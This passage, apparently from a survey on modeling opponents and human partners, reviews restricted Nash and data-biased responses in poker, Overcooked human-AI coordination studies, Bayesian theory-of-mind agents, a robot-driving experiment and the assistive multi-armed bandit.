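Johanson and colleagues' second method, the restricted Nash response, allows for a wrong model. They imagine that someone tosses a weighted coin before each hand, and that the agent can't see the result. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model M for the whole hand. Otherwise, the opponent may play in whatever way hurts the agent most. The agent then looks for the policy R that maximizes

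p · U(M, R) + (1 − p) · min over O of U(O, R)

where O ranges over all possible opponents. At p = 0 this gives an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 a best response to the model. The researchers motivate it with a program whose designer has released a new version. If about 75 percent of hands will go as before, then p should be 0.75.

A player can greatly reduce the worst-case loss by giving up a little of the expected gain against the model. Suppose the model of a rock-paper-scissors opponent predicts rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns 0.25 per game against the model, but loses 1 per game to an opponent who always plays scissors. If p is between 2/3 and 8/9, the restricted Nash response plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It earns 1/6 per game against the model, which is two thirds of the maximum, and its expected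 loss is at most 1/3 per game against any opponent.

A player who used a weighted coin to choose between paper and an equilibrium policy could also earn 1/6, but would risk losing 2/3. That player sometimes plays scissors, which is the worst move against the model. The restricted Nash response never plays scissors and plays rock more often, which protects it against an opponent who exploits how often it plays paper.

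The method also limits the possible loss. Count payoffs from the game's value, so that an equilibrium policy scores at least zero against everyone. The restricted Nash response must score at least as well on the formula as an equilibrium policy does, so its total can't be negative. Rearranging gives

worst-case loss ≤ p/(1 − p) × gain against the model

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) states this bound explicitly. At p = 0.5, the agent can't lose more to any opponent than it would win against the model, but at p = 0.9 it could lose up to nine times as much.

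### Safety limits

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a policy ε-safe if its expected payoff against any opponent is at most ε below what the game guarantees. Their agent picks the ε-safe policy that does best against the model. This policy is hard to compute in a large game, but Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is a best ε-safe policy against the model when ε equals the response's own worst-case loss. If another policy with no greater worst-case loss did better against the model, it would also score higher on the formula, and the agent would have chosen it instead. A designer can therefore try different values of p until the worst-case loss is acceptable.

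McCracken and Bowling also change ε during a match. The allowance grows when the agent earns more than the safe value and shrinks when it earns less, so an agent whose model keeps failing returns to safe play. In the long run, its average payoff is at least the safe value. They tested this on 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents, all from a rock-paper-scissors competition. With the allowance added, 15 scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. Equilibrium play was safe, but a program that used it, choosing its moves at random, came 20th out of 25.

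In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response had a worst-case loss of about 100 millibets in the simplified game. The twins' models were then nearly interchangeable. Against S1239, the restricted Nash response won 111 with the right model and 105 with the twin's. Against S1399, it won 112 and 106. Using the twin's model lost only about 15 percent of the gain over equilibrium play in each case, compared with 86 and 54 percent before.

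The cautious response to S1239 won slightly more from S1239 than the frequentist best response did, 111 compared with 106. This couldn't have happened if the frequentist response had been a true best response. Its model of S1239 was an estimate in a simplified game, so some caution helped even when the model was of the right opponent.

Caution greatly reduced winnings against very weak opponents. The robust response to A60 won 582 millibets from A60 instead of 2,170, although CFR5 won only 93. Against the opponents it was not built to beat, each of the seven robust responses did worse than CFR5's equilibrium play, by between 2 and 47 millibets. Their averages over the whole field ranged from 43 to 78, compared with CFR5's 56, but those averages include the opponent that each response was built to beat.

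Johanson and colleagues tested two agents, each of which used a learning algorithm to choose among four responses according to their results during a match of 1,000 hands. One agent had frequentist best responses, and the other had restricted Nash responses, which are more robust. Against two competition programs that neither agent had a model of, the agent with restricted Nash responses won more than the equilibrium program did, while the agent with best responses performed poorly.

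### Trusting the model only where there is data

The safety limit holds even if the model is wrong, but the gain doesn't. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested how the gain depends on the data, using an overly aggressive program similar to one called Orange. Any policy in the same simplified game could gain at most 28 millibets per hand by exploiting the test program's weaknesses.

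With a million recorded hands, raising p, the trust placed in the model, always increased winnings against the model, but beyond a certain point it reduced winnings against the real opponent. The response had overfitted to accidents in the recorded data. With fewer than about 100,000 hands, raising p made the response less profitable and easier to exploit, and the response could do worse than equilibrium play.

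The source of the recordings mattered as much as their number. A million hands of the program playing against itself were useless for this method, because they mostly covered the situations that the program usually reaches. The response tends to steer the game into other situations, where the model had only its default assumption that the opponent calls.

A single value of p can't represent this problem, because the same model may rest on thousands of observations in one situation and none in another. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response therefore gives each situation its own probability that the opponent follows the model. If there are no observations, the probability is zero, and the agent prepares for the worst possible opponent in that situation. One version raises the probability in a straight line until there are ten observations, so four observations give at most 0.4. Another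 sets it to

n/(s + n)

where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. This version has a Bayesian interpretation. It is the best policy for the least favorable prior belief about the opponent, provided that the belief counts for no more than s observations in any situation.

Both versions avoided the overfitting, even at the highest level of trust. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded hands, the straight-line version gained very little, but it became only marginally more exploitable at levels of trust below the highest. It also worked well with the self-play recordings, although recordings of play against the random program still worked better.

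In another test, trusting the model fully after a single observation removed the default assumption but still led to overfitting, so inaccurate frequencies in rarely seen situations were a separate problem.

### Larger games and less data

These methods require solving a whole game, or a simplified version of it. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, reduced the work by sampling only the relevant parts of the game tree. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý instead look a few moves ahead during play and estimate the value of what follows. Their best-response method won 1.77 big blinds per hand against SlumBot, a public poker program, in no-limit Texas Hold'em when its model was SlumBot's actual policy, compared with 1.39 and 1.26 for two earlier methods. They consider best responses too easily undermined by model errors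 for real play, where nobody has an exact model, and also developed a restricted Nash version. In Leduc hold'em with p = 0.5, that version's worst-case loss rarely reached a tenth of its gain.

That method assumes that the opponent plays perfectly beyond the moves it examines, so it misses later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so a player who puts their ship there should always win. The earlier method scored 0.25 out of a possible 1 when it looked only one or two of the opponent's moves ahead. The paper's new method, which also uses the opponent model beyond that limit, scored 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents in Leduc hold'em, however, it won only about 2 percent more than the earlier method.

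In the newest work, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent calculates the worst-case loss of a complete policy before using it, and rejects any policy whose loss would exceed a fixed budget. A wrong model can then reduce the agent's winnings but can't make its expected loss exceed the budget. Li and Huang also tested a simpler agent that used the same estimates but played a full best response half the time. It won about the same amount from 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, but at one point its policy could have lost 2.04 chips per hand to a worst-case opponent, compared with the budget of 0.15.

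Li and Huang's agent earned only about 18 percent of what a best response to each opponent's exact policy would have earned, mainly because it had too little data. If an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time instead of the expected 10 percent, the agent needs about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation to be sure of the difference, but an 800-hand match provides only tens of them. Among twelve opponents whose small errors were spread over many decisions, the agent found enough evidence to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

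### From opponents to partners

A robot will not see a person in each situation thousands of times, and people change as they learn. The poker results therefore probably understate how wrong a fitted model of a person would be. But a person may be much further from optimal play than S1239 was, in which case there would be more to gain from modeling them, and a given error would matter less.

The safety guarantee does not carry over to partners, because a partner's mistakes, unlike an opponent's, hurt the agent. The restricted Nash response also becomes far too cautious if it treats the free part of the partner's behavior as hostile. In the earlier example, the safe action is worth 6, and the tailored action is worth 10 if the partner goes left and −40 otherwise. With a model that gives left a 95 percent chance, the agent would choose the tailored action only if p, the probability that the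 partner follows the model, were above 0.968.

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, study games in which the players' interests only partly conflict, and find that safety limits and the restricted Nash response can both fail to protect the agent. If the other player has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, a safety limit rules nothing out, and the agent plays a full best response to its prediction. With the restricted Nash response, trusting a prediction more can lower the agent's payoff even when the prediction is right.

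Their alternative assumes that the other player either follows the prediction or does what is best for themselves, given the agent's policy. With a shared payoff, the second possibility is a partner who always cooperates perfectly, as in the coordination form of the near-optimal assumption. This can make the agent too optimistic. Suppose the model correctly predicts left 85 percent of the time, which makes the tailored action worth 2.5. An agent that gives equal weight to the model and to a perfect partner values that action at (2.5 + 10)/2 = 6.25, so it chooses it over the safe action, which is worth 6.

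In Johanson and colleagues' table, most responses to a wrong model lost to the opposing programs, even though those programs were not deceiving anyone. This casts some doubt on Damer and Gini's suggestion that prediction errors matter less in more cooperative games because the other player has less reason to deceive.

The data-biased response relies on its model in each situation only as far as the observations there allow, and this rule is the easiest part of this research to apply to a human partner. A designer who applies it still has to decide what the agent should expect of the partner where it has no observations. Poker programs assume the worst case there, which would make most joint work impossible.

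## Overcooked experiments with copied and real human partners

Carroll and colleagues used their version of Overcooked to compare several assumptions an agent could make about its partner. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

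The study used five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks block each other unless they go around in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions the long way around, but passing them across the counter is faster.

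The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, dropping those that scored less than about what one person could manage alone. They split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's partner model and the other became the test partner. Each clone chose its actions based on 64 features of the current situation, with no record of earlier events. The researchers trained five versions of each clone and deliberately created some of the mismatch by picking a test partner that was slightly better at the game than the model, since a clone would probably play worse than the person it copied. In the first three kitchens, most clones playing with themselves did about as well as an average person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

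Six kinds of agent then played with the test clone. Self-play agents had trained by reinforcement learning with copies of themselves, and population-trained agents had trained in a group of three. A joint planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. These three rely on the coordination form of the near-optimal assumption. A second planner used the first clone as its partner model, another reinforcement learner trained with that clone, and the sixth agent was the first clone itself.

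The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the test clone, they struggled to match even the score of a clone playing in their place. The learner trained with the first clone did much better, coming closer to the score of an agent trained with the test clone itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to errors in the first clone. In most kitchens, this learner had begun training in self-play and gradually switched to the first clone. Without that start, it tended to let the clone do all the work.

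### Why the planner got stuck

Planning was so slow that the researchers could test it in only two kitchens. The planner did well when it had an exact model of the clone it was playing with, but when it used the other clone as its model, it often got stuck and scored far less. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made every agent in these tests deterministic, including the clones. If the planner and its partner blocked each other, nothing in the kitchen changed, so each chose the same action again, often until the game ended.

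A little randomness would have ended most of these standoffs. If the partner did something else on one step in ten, a loop would have only a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 steps. Some of the clones had a similar problem when the researchers first built them. They kept walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

Making the clones deterministic also made the mismatch larger. Suppose that at some junction one clone goes left 51 percent of the time and up 49 percent of the time, while the other does the reverse. The total variation distance between them is only 0.02. But if each always takes its most likely action, one always goes left, the other always goes up, and the distance is 1. The two clones could therefore have had similar probabilities and still behaved quite differently in the planning tests. Carroll and colleagues do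 not report how often this happened.

The planner with the exact model could foresee every move its partner would make because the partner was deterministic, which no person is. The planning tests therefore probably overstate both the gain from modeling and the loss from mismatch. Each planning game also lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 in the other experiments. The researchers multiplied the scores by four to make them comparable, so one soup more or less changed the result by 80 points.

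The planning tests show that a best response to a nearly correct model can fail completely if a small error leads to a situation with no way out. They don't show how much a planner would lose with a partner whose moves vary. Measuring that would require pairing the planner with a partner that acts somewhat randomly, or the learning agent with a deterministic one, and Carroll and colleagues report neither test.

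The learning agent provides better evidence about the effect of mismatch because its partners kept their randomness. Although it used the same imperfect clone as the planner, it retained much of the gain. The two methods differed in several ways besides determinism, so this result doesn't show that learning is inherently more robust than planning.

### The first test with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, either a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or one trained with a clone. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

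These figures leave out 41 games, about one in seven. Some recordings were broken, and in many other games the participants didn't try to cook and got in the agent's way, perhaps to see what it would do. The researchers identified these games by looking through the data. When they restored the games, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06), but the advantage over population training was significant. The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect in this second analysis, but its F(2,250) = 4.10 gives p ≈ .018. Both analyses also appear to treat a person's games as independent. If some people play better than others, the true p-values are higher.

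The agents that expected a partner like themselves did worst with people, as they had with the clone. The self-play and population-trained agents were also poor predictors of what the participants would do, while the clones predicted it fairly well. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

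The clone-trained agent had a smaller advantage with people than with the test clone, probably because people are willing to give way. A person soon learns which way an inflexible agent will go and stays clear of it, so self-play agents scored better with people than the simulations suggested. The clone-trained agent needed less accommodation, so it gained less. Carroll and colleagues also think it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clones modeled people poorly there. A bad model seems to have removed most of the gain without making the agent clearly worse than the alternatives.

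Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation of their results. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the learner to more situations, which might make the learner a better partner even if the clone doesn't resemble a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should have provided variety too and didn't help. But they also suggested training with a collection of human models that need not be accurate, as long as the models together cover what people might do.

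### Many partners and no human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, took this idea further by leaving out the human recordings. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, 32 agents each learn the game separately in self-play. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and the finished one. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions. The separately trained partners settle on different conventions, and the early versions stand in for people who play badly.

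An example shows why training with varied partners could work better than training with a realistic clone. Suppose that 70 percent of people always go clockwise around the ring and the rest always go counterclockwise. A clone without memory, fitted to all of them, chooses clockwise 70 percent of the time on each lap. An agent that trains with this clone can't learn that one lap predicts the next, so it always expects clockwise and, with real people, is right on seven laps out of ten on average. Another agent trains equally often with two partners, one who always goes clockwise and one who always goes counterclockwise. Those proportions are wrong, but the agent learns to watch which way its partner goes on the first lap and expect the same afterward. With real people, it's right on at least nine laps out of ten.

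In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, ahead of teams with the agent trained with a human clone (t(1707) = 7.8) and teams with the self-play agent (t = 12.3). The clone-trained agent again did better than the self-play agent (t = 4.5). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but this preference was barely statistically significant (p = .047).

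Variation in the partners' skill mattered more than the number of partners. In games with a human clone, the full method, which trained with 32 self-play partners and early versions of each, averaged 10.6 deliveries. It averaged 4.7 without the early versions, and 8.4 with them but only 4 partners. Going beyond 32 partners made little difference. This fits Carroll and colleagues' observation that their planner expected a partner who moved much faster than people do. Participants in the new study stood still for much of the time, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do.

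The comparison with the clone-trained agent is less clear than the size of the difference suggests. Strouse and colleagues had recordings of only five games per kitchen, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of them to build the clone that the agent trained with. They also compared training with one clone to training with 96 partners, so the result may reflect the number of partners as much as where they came from. They cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) for the finding that agents coordinate more reliably with unfamiliar programs after training with several human clones instead of one.

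Strouse and colleagues also trained 32 agents together in one population. When paired with people, these agents delivered about as much soup as the clone-trained agent. In the earlier study, population training had been no better than self-play. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's population of three was too small to stay diverse.

### Unusual preferences and different conventions

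Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play learns to score points, even if the early versions are still bad at it, but people may have other goals. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show this problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup, so the agent trained with them never learned to help with tomato soup. When its partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

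Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives each training partner a private reward for events such as picking up a tomato or putting down a dish. The researchers choose the reward weights at random, train a partner for each set of weights, and discard near-duplicates. Each resulting partner is near-optimal for its own reward. The final pool has 36 partners, half trained with private rewards and half trained for the game's score.

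Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy there is a private reward under which that policy is optimal. This is of little use to a designer, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. Whether the pool covers real people depends on which events the designer lists.

The benefit was largest with a scripted partner who only put tomatoes in pots. The HSP agent scored 277.9 with this partner, while three agents whose training partners had no private rewards scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, teams with the HSP agent scored 382.5 on average, compared with 317 to 324 for the other three. The other agents tended to ignore the middle pot. HSP was also better in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions across the counter more often,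 but not in Asymmetric Advantages or Coordination Ring. In a simple kitchen, people trying to score points probably behave in ways that the other agents' training partners already covered.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for partners who differ in ways that affect teamwork. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work well together, so counting differences in their actions can mislead. Their method, CoMeDi, trains a series of partners. Each new partner has to score well when paired with a copy of itself and badly when paired with the most compatible of the earlier partners.

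Rewarding a partner for scoring badly with earlier partners encourages sabotage. The partner can learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, check whether the other player picks it up, and stop cooperating if not. It then scores badly with the earlier partners even though its cooking strategy is no different from theirs. CoMeDi prevents this by starting some training games with a mixture of self-play and play with earlier partners, then switching without notice to ordinary self-play. A partner that stopped cooperating before the switch loses points in self-play.

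Twenty-five people played with CoMeDi and three other agents in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without its protection against sabotage, 2.24 for an agent whose training partners differed only in their actions, and 2.08 for an agent trained by self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25, significantly less than with CoMeDi (p = .045). The study did not include an agent trained with a human clone.

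Sarkar and colleagues also checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions the participants followed. Twenty of the 25 were closest to the first, which was the one self-play had found. Three were closest to the eighth and two to the third, but nobody kept to a single convention throughout. Self-play did badly in this study even though it had found the most common human convention, probably because it couldn't handle people departing from that convention.

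### Adapting to one partner

An agent that has trained with many partners still has to work out which kind it has met. *CooT* does this with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its training data are recordings of 36 of HSP's partners with private rewards, each playing with an agent trained to be its best response. The transformer learned to predict that agent's next action, given up to five earlier games with the same partner. When it plays with someone new, it starts with no earlier games and adds each one as it finishes, without changing its parameters.

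With simulated partners in five kitchens, CooT averaged 68.8 points per game, compared with 56.2 for HSP. The difference was greatest in kitchens that required close coordination. In Coordination Ring with several recipes, CooT scored 46.0 and HSP 29.4, but in the ordinary version CooT was no better. CooT did worse when its memory held more than five games, perhaps because the older games no longer reflected how its partner was playing.

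Thirty-six people then played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. CooT averaged 63.5 points. An agent trained with a maximum-entropy population (MEP), which is selected for varied behavior, averaged 53.0, and HSP averaged 40.5. A network that imitated the recorded best responses averaged 51.0. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. This setup suits an agent that remembers earlier games, but many real assistants would also work with the same person repeatedly.

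The three methods ranked differently with people than with simulated partners. With simulated partners in the same kitchen, HSP and MEP scored almost the same, at 41.1 and 40.3, and both scored slightly higher than CooT. With people, MEP scored 12.5 points more than HSP, and CooT scored higher than both.

Carroll and colleagues had also proposed training one agent in many kitchens, where it would have to learn general habits of cooperation. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025, and their self-play agents worked well with people even in unfamiliar kitchens. Performance was poor when they also varied the partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got the combination to work by having the network also predict the kitchen's next state, which it can do well only if it anticipates the partner's move.

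The final agent trained in program-generated kitchens with six self-play partners at three levels of skill. Then 73 people played with it and five other agents in two kitchens it had not seen, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Four of the other agents had trained separately for each of these kitchens. The final agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

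This agent developed a rough model of people without being given one. Zhang and colleagues could use its internal state to predict where a human partner would move next better than chance, and to estimate the partner's skill. The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. With a well-trained simulated partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, relying on its partner to add another. With a poorly trained one, it took the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

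### Coverage or accuracy

Only three of these seven user studies included an agent trained on recordings of people. Carroll and colleagues found that the clone-trained agent was the best of their three, but neither of the other two had trained with a large, varied population. Strouse and colleagues found that training with a varied population worked better. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested both approaches with 80 people in Counter Circuit and a harder, two-ingredient version of it. In the harder version, however, the agent trained with a single human clone did better than agents trained with three kinds of simulated population, including Fictitious Co-Play.

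The number of possible strategies may explain the difference. In a simple kitchen, a few dozen self-play agents will probably find most of the strategies people use. In a complicated one, they may all miss something important that a clone built from even a few dozen recordings includes. CoMeDi's population never discovered tomato soup in the harder kitchen. Mixing onion and tomato strategies can permanently ruin a pot, and CoMeDi's protection against sabotage discourages partners that would do that to each other. An agent that has never seen a tomato soup during training has no way to recognize that its partner is making one.

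Liang and colleagues propose a method that combines the two approaches. They train one network to compress a recorded game into a few numbers that describe the player's style, and a second network to act in that style. Choosing new numbers produces new partners, including blends of those in the recordings. The recordings can come from people, programs, or both. When they came from the maximum-entropy population, the method raised the average score with people in the harder kitchen from 64 to 88.

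Their study also comes closest to testing coverage and accuracy separately. When they used the human recordings to generate many partners instead of one clone, the score improved in only one of the two kitchens. When they started from a simulated population and used the recordings to shift it toward more human styles, they got the best results in both kitchens, 60 and 43 percent above the strongest earlier methods. So data about people still helps when the range of partners is broad, and even a small amount can be very useful for choosing that range.

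*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) fits a human model that starts by assuming near-optimal play and corrects that assumption with recorded games, so the model only has to learn from the data how people depart from good play. Its tests use simulated humans, with one recorded game in each of 40 kitchens.

A larger or more varied set of training partners does not always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each training population differed in their choice of actions. CoMeDi's partners had the highest average divergence, 0.429, compared with 0.299 for the partners in Zhang and colleagues' own population, yet Zhang and colleagues' agent scored higher with people. Yu and colleagues found that leaving near-duplicate partners in the pool made the agent worse, even though the pool was larger. Variety seems to help when it includes the few differences that change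 what a good teammate should do.

Human clones are a poor way to settle such questions, although most of these studies use them for preliminary tests. Liang and colleagues left agents trained with a clone out of their simulated comparison because such agents can exploit habits that the training clone shares with the test clone. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that its clones stood in one place most of the time. Yu and colleagues found that clones covered only a narrow part of what people do.

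Scores from different papers are not comparable either. When Yu and colleagues retrained Fictitious Co-Play with their own settings, it scored 282.8 with a human clone in one position in Asymmetric Advantages, twice the best previously published result for that test. Most differences between methods are smaller than that. Researchers also tend to choose kitchens where they expect their methods to matter. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), for example, tested its 40 participants only in Counter Circuit and its harder version. Nearly all the studies pair one person with one agent, though *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also had two people share a kitchen with an agent.

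## Simulated tests of agents that reason about a partner's mind

The agents in the cooking studies picked up their partners' habits in training, mostly without any explicit account of why a partner acts as they do. A Bayesian theory-of-mind agent starts from such accounts. Its designer gives it a list of types, each a complete rule for how the partner might behave, such as "wants soup and takes the shortest route to it". The agent assigns each type a starting probability and updates these probabilities as it watches the partner:

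P(type | actions so far) ∝ P(type) × P(first action | type) × P(second action | type) × …

The agent chooses its next action by calculating what each option would earn with each type of partner, accounting for how that type would react later, and averaging the results weighted by its current probability for each type.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call this the type-based method. They prove that the agent's predictions eventually become accurate if the partner keeps to one type, that type is on the list, and the agent has not ruled it out from the start. In their tests on 78 simple repeated games, the agent had ten types to choose from and often identified the right one within three to five rounds. But its starting probabilities could still affect its long-run payoffs, because they influenced its first few actions, and those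 actions changed how the other player behaved afterward.

### When the true type is missing

An agent's list of possible partner types is unlikely to include an exact description of a person. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 6 and a tailored action worth 10 if the partner goes left and −40 if not. The partner goes left 85 percent of the time, so the safe action is better. The agent's list has only two types, one that goes left 95 percent of the time and one that goes left 60 percent of the time. The agent initially considers them equally likely, so it expects the partner to go left 77.5 percent of the time and correctly chooses the safe action.

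Suppose the agent sees which way the partner turns whatever it does itself. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favor of the 95 percent type by 0.95/0.60, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.05/0.40. After 85 left turns and 15 right turns, the odds are

(0.95/0.60)⁸⁵ × (0.05/0.40)¹⁵ ≈ 2,600 to 1

The agent is now almost certain that the partner goes left 95 percent of the time, so it chooses the tailored action, which is actually worth 2.5. It typically switches after about 30 turns and then earns less than it did before it learned anything about the partner. The agent favors the 95 percent type because it is closer to the partner's behavior than the other type is, with a KL divergence from the partner of 0.07 compared with 0.15. An agent that just counted how often the partner went left would have estimated 85 percent and kept choosing the safe action.

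The agent's near-certainty means only that the other type fits worse. Albrecht and colleagues write that these probabilities "are no measure of truth". The same 100 turns contain strong evidence against the winning type, which predicts about 5 right turns. If that type were correct, the chance of seeing 15 or more would be about 1 in 7,000.

Partners who change their behavior cause a different problem. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner switches between them at random. Once the agent has seen both moves, it has ruled out both types and can't predict anything. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding up the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This solves the problem, but it can keep the agent from becoming certain about a partner who never changes. If the types are "always A" and "A or B at random", and the partner always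 plays A, the agent gives the correct type a probability of only 2/3 however long it watches.

A wrong list can also be harmless. In another of their examples, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent has to match the partner's move once. One type on the list always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the second move will be right, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. If the list instead contains only a type that alternates in the opposite order, the agent chooses wrongly every time and never succeeds, although it always expects to succeed on the next move. This resembles the loops in Carroll and colleagues' planning tests. Adding a model that learns from the partner's moves would eventually break the cycle.

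### Testing a model during the interaction

An agent can check its model while it works. In a test that Albrecht and colleagues propose, the agent uses its model to generate an imaginary record of the partner's moves, then compares how well the real and imaginary records fit the model. It also generates many more imaginary records to learn how much the scores differ by chance. If the difference for the real record is too extreme, the agent rejects the model and can try other models or fall back on the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Counting how often the partner makes each move would not be enough, because a model's predictions can change from one step to the next. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht, 2019) reports that the test was highly accurate and needed little computation.

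The test checks for wrong predictions, whether or not they affect the agent's decisions. With enough data, it would reject a model that predicts left 95 percent of the time when the true figure is 93 percent, even though the tailored action is still the better choice. If the true figure is 91 percent, the tailored action is slightly worse than the safe one, but a test at the usual 5 percent level would typically need about 140 observations to detect the error.

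### A driving robot with the wrong theory of mind

The driving study by Swamy and colleagues shows how well a theory-of-mind model can work when it is systematically wrong. A robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated driver follows behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot's best plan is to merge left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room.

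The researchers compared two ways of predicting the driver. In the theory-of-mind model, the driver knows the robot's plan and chooses the best response according to their own preferences. The robot learned the weights of these preferences from recordings. The alternative was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements without assuming any goals.

When the assumptions were right, the robot with the theory-of-mind model merged in front of the driver before seeing any data on how the two cars interact. It could do so because the model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions will react to a car that cuts in. The network never learned this from ordinary recordings, or from its own driving, because it always let the driver pass. It learned to predict this reaction only from recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data as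 the theory-of-mind model.

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways. Four of these drivers have already been described, namely the short-sighted one, the aggressive one and the two blind-spot variants. Of the other four, one swerved away at the first sign that the robot was entering their lane, and one could not accelerate or turn as sharply as the model assumed. Another was less concerned about cars beside them than about cars in their own lane, and the last drove slowly and panicked and stopped when a car came close behind.

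The theory-of-mind model did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, the network caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the researchers gave the network data from a robot that knew how the driver had changed. The theory-of-mind model also did better when the researchers trained both models with the original driver and tested them with the changed ones.

Some of the changed drivers were slower, which made merging easier. With the aggressive driver, the model's error happened to compensate for the robot's short planning horizon. Suppose merging loses 2 points within the few steps the robot looks ahead but gains 5 later. If the robot predicts the driver correctly, it predicts only the loss and stays back. If it wrongly expects the driver to brake, it might predict a gain of 1, merge, and end up 3 points ahead. The actual robot benefited this way, although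 a reward function that gave more weight to safety might not have favored such an aggressive merge.

These results show that a theory-of-mind model can work even when its assumptions are wrong. All eight errors were systematic, and several made little difference to what the robot should do. The model also assumed that the driver pursued their own goals optimally, which is a version of the near-optimal assumption. The study is therefore evidence that such an assumption, with goals estimated from data, can work better than a more flexible fitted model. It doesn't isolate the modeling gain. With the original driver, a robot that learned by trial and error, without a model of the driver, did far worse than the theory-of-mind robot, but it also couldn't plan ahead.

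Swamy and colleagues warn that in another environment, a wrong theory of mind could combine particularly badly with short-sighted planning. They expect a network with enough suitable data to do better in general. In an earlier version of their task, the robot approached from behind to make the driver move over. The researchers changed the task after noticing that predictions hardly mattered, since most wrong ones still led to the right plan.

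### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulates a person who doesn't know what they want and has to find out by trial and error. Each of four options gives 1 point with its own unknown probability and otherwise gives nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an option and the robot chooses one. The person sees whether it gives a point, but the robot sees only the requests.

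The researchers trained a robot for each of six kinds of person and tested every robot with all six. Five of the people were learners:

- A greedy learner asks for the option with the best average so far 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random.
- A win-stay learner asks for the same option again if it has just paid, and otherwise switches.
- A Thompson learner asks for each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.
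- A UCL learner (for "upper credible limit") favors options that could still turn out to be good, with some randomness.
- A Gittins learner follows a strategy that is optimal for someone learning alone who values early rewards more.

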